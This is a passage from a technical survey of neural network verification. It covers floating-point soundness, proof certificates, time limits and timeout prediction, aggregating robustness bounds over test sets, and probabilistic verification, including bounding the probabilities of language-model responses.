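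This requires extra arithmetic and loosens the bounds, so a verifier may have to split more often. Kaulen and colleagues include a description by PyRAT's developers, who call the tool sound for floating-point arithmetic. However, Jia and Rinard point out that a guarantee covering the network's rounding depends on how the network computes its sums. Switching to Winograd convolution or a shorter number format can invalidate the guarantee, so they recommend stating which implementations a verifier's proofs cover.

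A safety allowance is simpler. The verifier requires a margin of at least some τ, rather than any positive margin. In the example network, the smallest margin at distance ε is 1 − 2ε, so an allowance of τ = 0.01 lowers the best provable radius from 0.5 to 0.495.

Choosing τ is the hard part. For a sum of 1,000 products in single precision, the rounding error can reach about 6 × 10⁻⁵ times the sum of their absolute values. Later layers can magnify this error, and *TAO* describes carrying such bounds through a whole deep network as impractical. Basing τ on a few measured errors may be sensible, but it doesn't prove that τ is large enough. A fixed τ doesn't suit every network either, because multiplying all the scores by 10⁷ multiplies their rounding errors too. Jia and Rinard reject the similar shortcut of verifying at 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nothing shows that the difference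 is large enough.

One proposed solution is to change the network. If all weights and intermediate values are multiples of suitably coarse steps, every implementation can round to the same result, which removes the numerical error. The drawback is that someone then has to train and test the new network.

### A second verifier

Running a second verifier roughly doubles the computation, or more than doubles it if the second verifier is slower. It can expose programming errors as well as numerical ones. If one verifier reports a proof and the other an adversarial example, running the network on that example usually shows which verifier is right.

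Agreement between two verifiers is weaker evidence, because they can share a mistake. Running both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would not have exposed the pooling bug, so the second verifier should use a different library and, if possible, a different solver.

Another option is to prove parts of the verifier correct. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* for the component of the VERAPAK verifier that divides the input region. One such proof covers every later run of that component, but it does not cover the rest of the verifier.

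### Proof certificates

A verifier can also save a record of its proof, called a certificate, which a much simpler program can check. The certificate follows the search tree, with a split recorded at each branching point. Each leaf records why that part of the search space contains no adversarial example.

Take the example network at ε = 0.4, in the part where both neurons are active. An adversarial example there would have to satisfy

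1 − 2x1 ≤ 0 and x1 ≤ 0.4.

Adding twice the second inequality to the first gives 1 ≤ 0.8, which is false, so no such example exists. The certificate for this leaf consists of the multipliers 1 and 2. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) explains that, by the Farkas lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a leaf's linear constraints contradict each other.

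The checker confirms that the splits cover every case and that the multipliers at each leaf lead to a contradiction. It also has to check any neuron ranges that the verifier derived. It can do this with exact fractions, so the result doesn't depend on the solver's tolerances. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check one set of multipliers grows in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

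The amount of work needed to check a proof depends mainly on the number of leaves. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the certificate grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes steps that the proof doesn't need. This made certificates 37% to 82% smaller and checking 30% to 88% faster, but added 7% to 20% to the verification time.

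A failed check doesn't mean that the network is unsafe. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the statement may be true even though the recorded proof is flawed. Still, a program computing anytime bounds should not raise the lower bound until it has a valid proof.

With a certificate, users have to trust the checker instead of the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) observes that Marabou's checker is part of Marabou, and recommends writing checkers in languages that make it easier to prove them correct. Few verifiers produce certificates so far, and Ladner and colleagues say that requiring them in the competition is a long-term goal. Even a valid certificate normally applies to the network in exact arithmetic, so the deployed program still needs its own error analysis.

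### Estimates that look like lower bounds

Some published "lower bounds" would be unproven even with exact arithmetic. GeoCert computes its starting bound by dividing the margin at the original input by a Lipschitz constant K. If K is too small, this calculation can give a number above the true radius.

CLEVER, a robustness score from 2018, estimates K from the network's gradients at randomly sampled points, so its lower bound is also an estimate. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless lists it among tools that return a verified safe radius.

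Their own program, DeepAgn, has a similar weakness. To get K, it takes the steepest slope between neighbouring points it has evaluated and multiplies it by a factor greater than 1. They call DeepAgn an anytime algorithm and argue that K becomes large enough in the limit. But K may still be too small at any finite stage, and an anytime bound has to be valid whenever the program stops.

Such an estimate can be far off, as the one-pixel network with a narrow dip shows. At brightness 0.5, its margin is 0.3 and falls with a slope of 3.2, so the true radius there is 0.3/3.2, or about 0.094. Suppose the program has sampled slopes only outside the dip and multiplies the steepest of them, 0.8, by 1.5 to get K = 1.2. It then reports a radius of 0.3/1.2 = 0.25, more than twice the true radius.

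A coarse grid can miss the same dip and also give a number above the true radius. L0-TRE's reported lower bounds are therefore estimates too, and would be even if its proof had no gap.

An adversarial example closer than the estimate shows that the estimate is too high, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the estimate is a bound. An estimate is still a reasonable first distance to try in a bisection.

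## Choosing a time limit and deciding when to stop

A verification run often either ends within seconds or outlasts any reasonable time limit. Someone checking many inputs can therefore spend most of the computing time on runs that never give an answer. Stopping a run early leaves its bounds valid but looser than they could have been, so choosing a time limit means deciding how much computing time to spend on tighter bounds.

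### Why running times vary so much

Branch and bound is fast when the first relaxation gives a positive bound, and slow when it has to split many times. The number of parts can double at every level of the search tree. Suppose a verifier bounds 1,000 parts per second and has to split every part to the same depth.

| Depth of the tree | Parts to bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 seconds |
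| 10 | 2,047 | 2 seconds |
| 20 | 2.1 million | 35 minutes |
| 30 | 2.1 billion | 25 days |

If one image's tree is ten levels deeper than another's, it takes about a thousand times as long to run. Real trees are uneven because some branches end early, but the growth is often similar. Doubling the time limit may therefore allow only one more level.

The depth depends mainly on how the smallest margin compares with the relaxation's error. In the example network, the triangle relaxation proves robustness at 0.3 without splitting, but proving it at 0.4 takes two splits. The smallest margin of a new image is unknown beforehand, and so is the depth.

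The right time limit also depends on the verifier, since a limit that suits one may be far too short for another. In Ladner and colleagues' report on the July 2026 competition, PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 collision-avoidance problems, while ACT took between 1.0 and 99.3 seconds. All of these networks have 300 neurons, so differences in size don't explain the spread.

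### What verifiers solve in a fixed time

In the regular track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (93.8%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Kaulen and colleagues reported that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems (95.4%) in the 2025 competition. The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 in 2026 and took in several harder ones, so the lower share that year doesn't mean the verifier got worse.

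One large, easy benchmark raises both totals. Each year it supplies 1,080 sentence-classification problems, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them within a limit of 20 seconds each. Without that benchmark, α,β-CROWN's share is 92.3% for 2025 and 90.9% for 2026.

The competition reports give the number of solved problems but not the number of timeouts, so an unsolved problem may be one where the verifier timed out, crashed, gave up or returned a wrong answer. Of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN left unsolved in 2026, 190 came from five image-classification benchmarks. The table lists these five and two that α,β-CROWN solved completely. The time limits are averages for 2026.

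| Benchmark | Time limit per problem | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 116 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 20 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 100 seconds | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 30 seconds | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 seconds | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Networks trained for provable robustness | 6 minutes | – | 63.3% |
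| Vision transformers | 100 seconds | 62.5% | 61.5% |

The sampled images seem to differ between the two years, which could explain a change of a point or two but not the larger improvement on CIFAR-100.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to whether verifiers can handle it. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, although some of those problems allow only one pixel to change. Nearly four in ten problems remained unsolved for the vision transformers, which are simplified versions with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Transformers multiply computed values together and contain other operations that are harder to relax than ReLU. VGG16 is the largest network whose size the 2026 report lists, so the competition provides no evidence that verifiers can handle anything larger.

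The share of problems a verifier solves is a reliable measure only if its proofs are correct. In 2026 ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other verifier reported more than 123. The benchmark's creators had removed most of the images with adversarial examples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its vision-transformer result needs confirmation. In 2025 NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, but 19 of them contradicted counterexamples when the organisers allowed a small tolerance.

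The benchmark of networks trained for provable robustness does include a count of timeouts. To find suitable problems, its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or 5%, and these timeouts alone used about 832 hours. The rate ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks. The 60 problems in the competition were chosen to over-represent hard cases, and three of the ten for each network had timed out in this test. This is why the solved share in the table is so much lower than 95%.

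### What a longer limit buys

A cactus plot shows the number of solved problems against running time. The curve usually climbs steeply at first, then becomes almost flat.

Many of the problems solved early need no splitting. SuperSimple, a program that runs only a PGD attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN, solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems (46%) in 2026. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Someone who mostly expects adversarial examples can therefore use a much shorter time limit than someone who needs proofs.

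Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) report an extreme case in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*. The Marabou benchmark, which shares its name with the verifier, consists of 500 queries on a small CIFAR-10 network. With a limit of 600 seconds per query on one H100 GPU, α,β-CROWN solved 193 of them. It solved at least 178 of these within ten seconds, so the remaining 590 seconds added at most 15. If the 307 unsolved queries all ran to the limit, they used 51.2 of the 51.7 GPU hours.

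Other curves flatten later. On a small fully connected network for classifying digits, α,β-CROWN solved 868 of 960 queries, taking over a minute on average for each one it solved. A ten-second limit would have left many of these queries unsolved.

The practical way to choose a limit is to run a random sample of perhaps 50 inputs with a generous limit, plot the number of answers against time, and pick the point beyond which another answer takes more computing time than it is worth. The sample should use the same network, verifier, hardware and distance as the full run. Copying the competition's limits is less sensible because they mostly reflect its budget. The organisers cap each benchmark at six hours in total, so the 186 collision-avoidance problems get 116 seconds each. The competition's GPUs are also slower than the H100.

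With a limit in seconds, the same run can finish on an idle machine and time out on a busy one. A limit on the number of parts is easier to reproduce, but it doesn't guarantee when the run will end.

### Rules for stopping

A fixed limit is the simplest stopping rule, but a program that can see its own bounds has better ones.

| Stop when | This suits |
|---|---|
| the bounds settle the decision | a yes-or-no requirement |
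| the gap is below a tolerance | a user who needs the radius itself |
| the gap has stopped shrinking | a program that can switch to another method |
| a predictor expects a timeout | many similar inputs |
| the time would help more on another input | many inputs with a shared budget |

**The decision is settled.** If an application requires a certain radius, the program can stop once that radius falls outside the interval between the lower and upper bounds. In the example network, the first relaxation and the first good attack give an interval from 1/3 to 0.5. The network therefore meets a requirement of 0.3 and fails one of 0.6, and only requirements between 1/3 and 0.5 justify splitting. Stopping under this rule loses nothing that matters to the decision, so a program should check it first.

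**The gap is small enough.** When there is no fixed requirement, such as when comparing the radii of many images, the program can stop once u − l is below a chosen tolerance. The tolerance should be no finer than the use requires. In bisection, going from 0.01 to 0.001 takes three or four more definite answers, and these come from the slowest queries, at the distances closest to the radius. For images with 256 brightness levels, one level is about 0.004, so an ℓ∞ tolerance of 0.0001 is rarely worth the time. For ℓ0, the natural tolerance is 1, because a gap of 1 already determines the radius.

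**Stopping when the gap stops shrinking** is risky. At ε = 0.4 in the example network, the first neuron split did not change the lower bound, and the second made it exact. A program that allowed only one split without progress would stop one split before the exact answer. Waiting for 100 or 1,000 splits without progress makes this mistake less likely, but in a large network the gap can stay the same for any number of splits.

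The proportion of branches already proved safe can show progress that the bounds don't show. In the example, it rises from 0 to 1/2 to 1. But it can also overstate progress. If every split proves one side safe and leaves the other open, the proportion is 99% after 99 splits, but it doesn't indicate how long the last branch will take.

A stalled bound is more informative when the method has a known limit. The optimisers for slopes and multipliers can't get past the best value of their relaxation, so it makes sense to start splitting when their bound levels off. When an attack stops improving, another attack or a new starting point may still succeed. In both cases the stall is a reason to change the method, and the program should stop only if there is nothing else to try.

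### Predicting a timeout

Kaulen and colleagues replaced such rules of thumb with a prediction learned from earlier runs. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the verifier on a set of training queries for up to 600 seconds each. Record a list of measurements every ten seconds, and note which queries were solved in the end.
2. For each of these checkpoints, train a random forest to predict timeouts from the measurements. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote, in this case 200 of them.
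3. On a new query, pause the verifier every ten seconds and give the current measurements to the forest for that checkpoint.
4. If its confidence in a timeout is above 99%, stop and return "unknown". Otherwise continue until the next checkpoint.

Some of the measurements stay fixed during a run, such as the margin at the original input, the lowest margin an attack found, the bounds before the first split and the number of unstable neurons. The others change as the search proceeds, such as the current global bounds, the number of branches, the proportion already proved safe, the depth of the tree and the time the latest batch took on the GPU.

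For α,β-CROWN, the most useful measurements were usually the number of branches and the current lower bound. The initial bounds were useful mainly at the early checkpoints. The number of unstable neurons was of little use, probably because the verifier never gets near the full depth of the tree in ten minutes.

The experiments covered three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, on up to eleven benchmarks each. Running time fell by 64% on average. Among queries still running after ten seconds, the forests identified 84% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the solvable queries.

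The 64% is an average of the percentages for 27 combinations of verifier and benchmark, so a benchmark that took one hour counts as much as one that took 90 hours. Total time fell by 77%, from 1,072 to 242 GPU hours, while the number of solved queries fell by 41 out of 13,348. Individual results varied widely.

| Benchmark and verifier | GPU hours, full runs | GPU hours, with prediction | Solved, full runs | Solved, with prediction |
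|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, α,β-CROWN | 51.73 | 2.47 | 193 | 192 |
| Marabou, VeriNet | 54.28 | 6.36 | 176 | 168 |
| Vision transformer, α,β-CROWN | 41.86 | 1.94 | 251 | 251 |
| Fully connected digits, α,β-CROWN | 31.44 | 21.97 | 868 | 868 |
| Small convolutional digits, α,β-CROWN | 1.26 | 1.00 | 979 | 969 |
| Small convolutional digits, Oval | 6.06 | 6.08 | 958 | 958 |

The largest loss was on the small convolutional network, where prediction saved about 16 minutes but lost ten answers. α,β-CROWN had failed on only one of the 980 queries, so the forests had almost no timeouts to learn from, and stopping runs early could save very little time. On the Marabou benchmark, VeriNet solved very few queries after the first ten seconds, so the forests had few slow successes to learn from and wrongly stopped 53% of them. A confidence of 99% therefore doesn't guarantee that only 1% of the stopped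 runs would have succeeded.

A lower confidence threshold saves more time and loses more answers. For VeriNet on CIFAR-100, the trade-off was as follows.

| Threshold | GPU hours | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| no prediction | 40.25 | 279 |
| 99% | 19.52 | 279 |
| 90% | 6.09 | 268 |
| 50% | 1.79 | 233 |

The 90% threshold seems like a good choice for a first survey of a network. It keeps 96% of the answers while using 15% of the time, and one can rerun the stopped queries later.

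Kaulen and colleagues compare their method only with full 600-second runs, but a shorter fixed limit is harder to beat. On the Marabou benchmark, α,β-CROWN with a ten-second limit would have used at most 1.4 GPU hours and solved at least 178 queries. Their prediction method solved up to 14 more queries and used about one more GPU hour. The extra hour is still worthwhile, but any sensible fixed limit would have saved most of the 49 hours that prediction saved.

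The reported savings also leave out the time needed for training. The researchers simulated the method on runs they had already completed, using four-fifths of each benchmark to train the forests and the rest to test them. Training a forest took less than a quarter of a second, but collecting its data requires full-length runs. For 1,000 queries like those in the Marabou benchmark, running 400 in full for training would use about 41 GPU hours, and running the other 600 with prediction would use about 3. Running all 1,000 in full would use 103 hours, so the saving would be 57% instead of 95%. The saving approaches 95% only when the new queries greatly outnumber the training ones.

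Each predictor was also specific to one benchmark and one verifier. The experiments don't show whether forests trained on one network work on another, and a new verifier version or a faster GPU could change the measurements enough to require new training runs. A longer time limit would certainly require them, because nobody would know which of the instances that timed out the verifier would have solved with more time. Running time was harder to predict than timeouts. Kaulen and colleagues tried to predict it after the first ten seconds and concluded that the results did not generalise well enough to be useful.

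When a predictor stops a run, the result is the same as for an ordinary timeout, and the prediction is not evidence for or against robustness.

### Dividing a budget among many inputs

Suppose someone has 20 hours on one GPU, or 72,000 seconds, to check 1,000 images at a fixed distance. Dividing the time equally gives each image 72 seconds. Suppose also that, as usual, the verifier solves most problems early and few later. It settles 700 images within 9 seconds each, averaging 4 seconds for those images, and each doubling of the time limit settles another 20.

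With equal shares, the verifier settles 760 images. But the easy images don't need their full shares, so it uses at most 22,600 seconds, and nearly 14 of the 20 hours remain.

The program can instead work in rounds. It runs every image for 9 seconds, drops the settled ones, and continues the rest until each has had 18 seconds, then 36, and so on. For each round after the first, the last column includes the full length of the round for every image that starts it.

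| Round | Time per image so far (seconds) | Images in the round | Settled so far | GPU seconds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1,000 | 700 | 5,500 |
| 2 | 18 | 300 | 720 | 8,200 |
| 3 | 36 | 280 | 740 | 13,240 |
| 4 | 72 | 260 | 760 | 22,600 |
| 5 | 144 | 240 | 780 | 39,880 |
| 6 | 288 | 220 | 800 | 71,560 |

With the same budget, the program now settles 800 images instead of 760. A fixed limit of 288 seconds would have done equally well, but you would have to know the curve in advance to choose it. Working in rounds also makes the whole job an anytime computation. If someone needs the GPU back after seven hours, the program has already settled at least 760 images, while a program that gave each image 288 seconds in turn might not have started on most of the images.

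The GPU time per settled image rises from about 8 seconds in the first round to about 26 minutes in the sixth. A user who sees this figure after each round may well decide to stop after the fourth and keep the remaining hours for another network.

Working in rounds requires a verifier that can save its search tree and resume. If the verifier has to restart each round, it repeats all the earlier work, and the budget in this example runs out during the fifth round, with between 760 and 780 images settled. Starting with a longer first round or tripling the limit each time reduces the repetition.

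Using a predictor to choose which images to continue can improve on the rounds. If one image has a 10% chance of being settled in the next 100 seconds and another has a 2% chance, the time is better spent on the first. If both chances are close to zero, neither is worth continuing.

When the aim is to narrow the intervals for the radius, the program should also take into account how much each answer would narrow them. Suppose one image has a gap of 0.4 between its bounds, and its next query has a 50% chance of giving an answer within a minute. That answer would halve the gap, so the expected reduction is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Another image has a gap of 0.02 and a 90% chance of an answer that would halve it, so the expected reduction is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The program should spend the minute on the first image, even though its query is more likely to time out.

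## Combining bounds over a test set, all inputs or a probability distribution

People usually want a figure for a whole network, such as its average robustness radius, the share of images it classifies robustly, or the probability of an unsafe output. Bounds on single inputs or regions combine into valid bounds on each of these figures, as long as the calculation includes the unfinished cases.

### Averages and shares over a test set

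Suppose a program has a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ on the radius rᵢ of every input in a test set. Adding up the inequalities and dividing by the number of inputs gives

mean of the lᵢ ≤ mean of the rᵢ ≤ mean of the uᵢ.

If no attack has found an adversarial example for some input, that input has no upper bound, and neither does the mean. For ℓ∞ and pixels between 0 and 1, the program can use an upper bound of 1 if the network gives some valid image a different class. Another option is to report bounds on the median, which also lies between the median lower bound and the median upper bound. The median upper bound is finite if fewer than half of the upper bounds are missing.

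Robust accuracy at distance ε is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly throughout the ball of radius ε around them. It is at least the certified share, which is the share of inputs proved robust at ε. It is at most the share that survives attack, which is the share of inputs that are classified correctly and have no known adversarial example within ε.

In a made-up test set of ten images, the program has finished seven to within 0.002 and run out of time on the other three.

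| Image | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| 7 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| 8 (unfinished) | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| 9 (unfinished) | 0.050 | 0.110 |
| 10 (unfinished) | 0.060 | 0.146 |

The mean radius of the ten images is between 0.029 and 0.050. Without the three unfinished images, the mean is between 0.020 and 0.022. This interval is much narrower, but it lies entirely below the valid one. The same happens with robust accuracy.

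| ε | Certified | Survives attack | Robust share of the seven finished images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 0.045 | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.100 | 0% | 20% | 0% |

At ε = 0.025 the robust accuracy is exactly 50%, even though three images are unfinished, because their lower bounds are high enough to show that they are robust at this ε. Excluding these images would discard that information.

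In this example the unfinished images are the most robust ones, so dropping them makes the network look worse. If the verifier had finished the most robust images first, dropping the rest would have made the network look better. The direction of the bias depends on the network, the verifier and the time limit, so nobody can correct for it without the missing bounds.

Replacing hard images with easier ones has the same effect. Bosman, Berger and colleagues had few verified images for some CIFAR-10 networks, but they decided against adding images just because a verifier could handle them. For the same reason, a percentage is hard to interpret if someone has already removed the images with known adversarial examples. Among the 99 correctly classified images in Deng and colleagues' six-pixel results for a digit network, 49 were proved robust and 12 were unsettled, so the robust share is between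 49% and 62%.

### Computing gap and sampling error

The interval is certain to contain the mean radius of the ten images. It may not contain the mean radius of all the images the network will process in use, because another ten images would have different radii. More computing time narrows the interval, but reducing this sampling error requires more images.

Suppose a verifier runs on 100 randomly chosen images and returns 50 proofs, 40 adversarial examples and 10 timeouts. The robust accuracy on these images is between 50% and 60%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, can extend this result to the distribution the images were drawn from. At 95% confidence, the interval is about 40% to 60% if 50 of the 100 images are robust, and about 50% to 70% if 60 are. Taking the lower end of the first interval and the upper end of the second gives about 40%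 to 70%, still with at least 95% confidence.

Settling the ten timeouts would narrow this interval by about 10 percentage points. Testing 10,000 images with the same mix of results would narrow it by about 18, to between 49% and 61%. Spending days on the last few timeouts therefore makes little sense with only 100 images, but timeouts account for most of the uncertainty in a test of 10,000.

### The distribution of radii

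Robust accuracy at one ε can hide large differences between networks, so Bosman, Berger and colleagues study the whole distribution of the radius over a set of images. They used 12 fully connected digit networks with ordinary training and the first 100 images from each of the training and test sets, leaving out those that a network misclassified. They searched distances from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, with a limit of one hour per query. Failed queries, mostly timeouts and memory errors, left a gap wider than one step between the lower and upper bounds in only 61 of 2,301 cases.

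One network was robust on 100% of the training images at ε = 0.012, and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04 the order reversed, with 49% for the first and 66% for the second. The result of a comparison at a single distance can therefore depend on the distance chosen.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the radii are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The test also found no significant difference between the training and test images. Bosman, Berger and colleagues suggest that a fitted curve could make it unnecessary to verify large numbers of inputs. This may work for a rough average, but it is risky for rare, very fragile inputs, since a sample of 100 images contains few of them. A fitted curve also doesn't give valid bounds, because it is only a model of the radii, and the log-normal shape generally failed to hold for the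 adversarially trained networks tested.

An average over a test set also depends on the mix of classes. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences between the distributions for different digits in most cases. An average over equal numbers of every digit may therefore be wrong for an application whose inputs are mostly 1s and 7s.

### A confidence threshold for every possible input

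A test set always leaves out some inputs, but no useful classifier is robust to a given change at every input, because some inputs lie right next to a decision boundary. *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2024) therefore considers only inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence, measured by the margin for the class. Its program, VHAGaR, looks for the smallest threshold δ such that a given kind of change can't alter the class of any input with confidence δ or more. The change can be an ℓ∞ perturbation or something more visible, such as brightening the image or blacking out part of it.

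In the example network, suppose each of the two inputs can change by up to 0.1. The point (0.45, 0) has a margin of 0.1, and moving it to (0.55, 0) makes the margin −0.1, so the confidence threshold is above 0.1. The Lipschitz constant of 4 shows that the change can lower the margin by at most 0.4, so inputs with a margin above 0.4 are safe, and 0.4 is an upper bound on the threshold. The true threshold is 0.2, because (0.4, 0) has that margin and can move to (0.5, 0), where the margin is 0. Attacks raise the lower bound here and proofs reduce the upper bound, the opposite of what happens with the radius.

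VHAGaR writes the problem as a mixed-integer program with two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the changed input. The solver maximises the network's confidence on the original input while requiring it to misclassify the changed input. Every solution found gives a lower bound on the threshold, and the solver's best bound gives an upper bound, so the solver can stop at any time. Using two copies doubles the number of on/off variables for the neurons, which can square the number of combinations. VHAGaR reduces the work in two ways.

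The first is to look for dependencies between the copies. If the change blackens one pixel, every first-layer neuron that doesn't take that pixel as input has the same value in both copies, so one switch is enough for both. In Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's small example, three of the four first-layer neurons need only one switch each. Blackening the pixel can only lower the fourth neuron's value, which gives an inequality between its two switches.

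VHAGaR also runs an attack to get a good lower bound before the solver starts. An ordinary attack starts from a known image, but this one has to search for the image as well as the change. It starts with images that cover a wide range of confidences, then adjusts both the images and the changes to raise the network's confidence in each original while making it misclassify the changed version. The highest confidence it reaches becomes the solver's first lower bound, and the switch values that most of the results share become hints for the solver.

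On a digit network with 540 neurons, the solver found the exact threshold in 72 seconds with both additions, but still had a large gap after ten minutes without them. Across several networks for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images, the mean gap after three hours was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. These gaps are differences between class scores, so they depend on the scale of those scores. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also report ratios, which are easier to interpret. VHAGaR's lower bounds were 6.5 times higher than Marabou's, and its upper bounds were 13.1 times lower. The two additions made VHAGaR 78.6 times faster.

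The upper bound is useful in practice because it applies to unseen images. If the network classifies a new image with confidence above this bound, the given change can't alter the class, and no further verification is needed. The lower bound is harder to interpret because the input that produced it may be meaningless noise. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen acknowledge that their definition includes such inputs, because nobody has a formal description of all meaningful images. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner raise the same objection to checking the entire input space and propose modelling the input distribution.

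### Adding up probabilities

If the distribution of the inputs is known, branch and bound can compute bounds on the probability that the network behaves correctly. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, do this as follows:

1. Start with the whole input space as one part, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.
2. Take the parts with the highest probability and compute a lower and an upper bound on the margin in each.
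3. If the margin is positive throughout a part, add the part's probability to the lower bound.
4. If the margin is negative throughout, subtract the part's probability from the upper bound.
5. Split the undecided parts and return to step 2.

The gap always equals the total probability of the undecided parts. In the example network, if x2 is fixed at 0 and x1 is uniformly distributed between −0.8 and 0.8, the margin is 1 − 2·ReLU(x1) and the true probability of a correct answer is 0.8125.

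| Split at | What it settles | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | nothing | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | −0.8 to 0 is safe | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 is safe | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 is unsafe | 0.75 | 0.875 |

When a program bounds the smallest margin, one difficult part of the input set can keep the lower bound low for the whole run. When it bounds a probability instead, every settled part with positive probability tightens one of the bounds, and a difficult part adds to the gap between them only in proportion to its probability. The probability bound is also a weaker guarantee, since a network can be correct with probability 0.999 and still have an adversarial example very close to a particular input.

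Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds are valid at every step and converge to the true probability. Convergence requires that the margin bounds become exact as the parts shrink, that the program eventually selects every part and every input dimension for splitting, and that a margin of exactly zero has probability zero. Their fastest splitting rule doesn't meet the condition on dimensions, but a variant that regularly cuts the longest side does and is about as fast. Boetius and colleagues do not account for rounding errors.

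One experiment measured how often three collision-avoidance networks violate a safety property when all inputs are equally likely. It ran on a desktop computer without a GPU. Another program computed the exact values, taking between 4.6 and 12.4 hours per network.

| Running time | N4,3 | N4,9 | N5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
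| 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact value | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |

Running for ten seconds is enough to show that none of the three networks violates the property on more than 5% of inputs. Running for an hour, 360 times as long, makes the intervals 4 to 16 times narrower.

The same bounds can settle questions about fairness. Suppose they show that a hiring network accepts between 40% and 45% of disadvantaged applicants and between 45% and 50% of the others. The ratio of the two rates is then at least 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, which satisfies a common legal rule of thumb that it should be at least 0.8. The program can therefore stop without computing either rate exactly.

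This method works best with few inputs, because it splits the input space itself. On a benchmark for predicting income from census data, it handled up to seven variables within an hour but not eight. It also needs a distribution for which it can calculate the probability that an input falls in a given box, and nobody has such a distribution for photographs.

### Probability bounds for language models

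A language model provides an exact probability distribution over its responses. It generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to bound the probability that the response to a given prompt passes a check by a fixed program.

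BEAVER keeps a tree of partial responses. At each step it takes the most probable unsettled one and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. When a response is complete, BEAVER checks it and adds its probability to the lower bound if it passes, or subtracts it from the upper bound if it fails. If responses with a total probability of 0.5 have passed and responses with a total of 0.2 have failed, the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.5 and 0.8.

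Wadhwa and colleagues prove that this order settles every response above a chosen probability, called the tolerance, with the fewest runs of the model. The tolerance applies to each response separately, so it doesn't limit the total gap between the bounds. For example, a thousand unsettled responses with a probability of 0.0005 each leave a gap of 0.5. In a toxicity test of the language model Qwen2.5-14B, BEAVER reached its tolerance of 0.001 on all 300 prompts, but the average lower and upper bounds were 0.004 and 0.394.

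Even wide bounds can be enough for a decision. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below 0.9. With another model, Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER proved that 281 of the 300 toxicity prompts were risky and one was safe. They also tested a method that draws random responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Its bounds are valid too, but it proved only 52 prompts risky, because long responses take a lot of computation to generate and repeated ones don't tighten the bounds. On prompts about insecure code, BEAVER proved only 1.2 times as many prompts risky as this method did across all five models.

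The prompts included instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The responses were also at most 32 tokens long. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, and Wadhwa and colleagues leave longer ones to future work.

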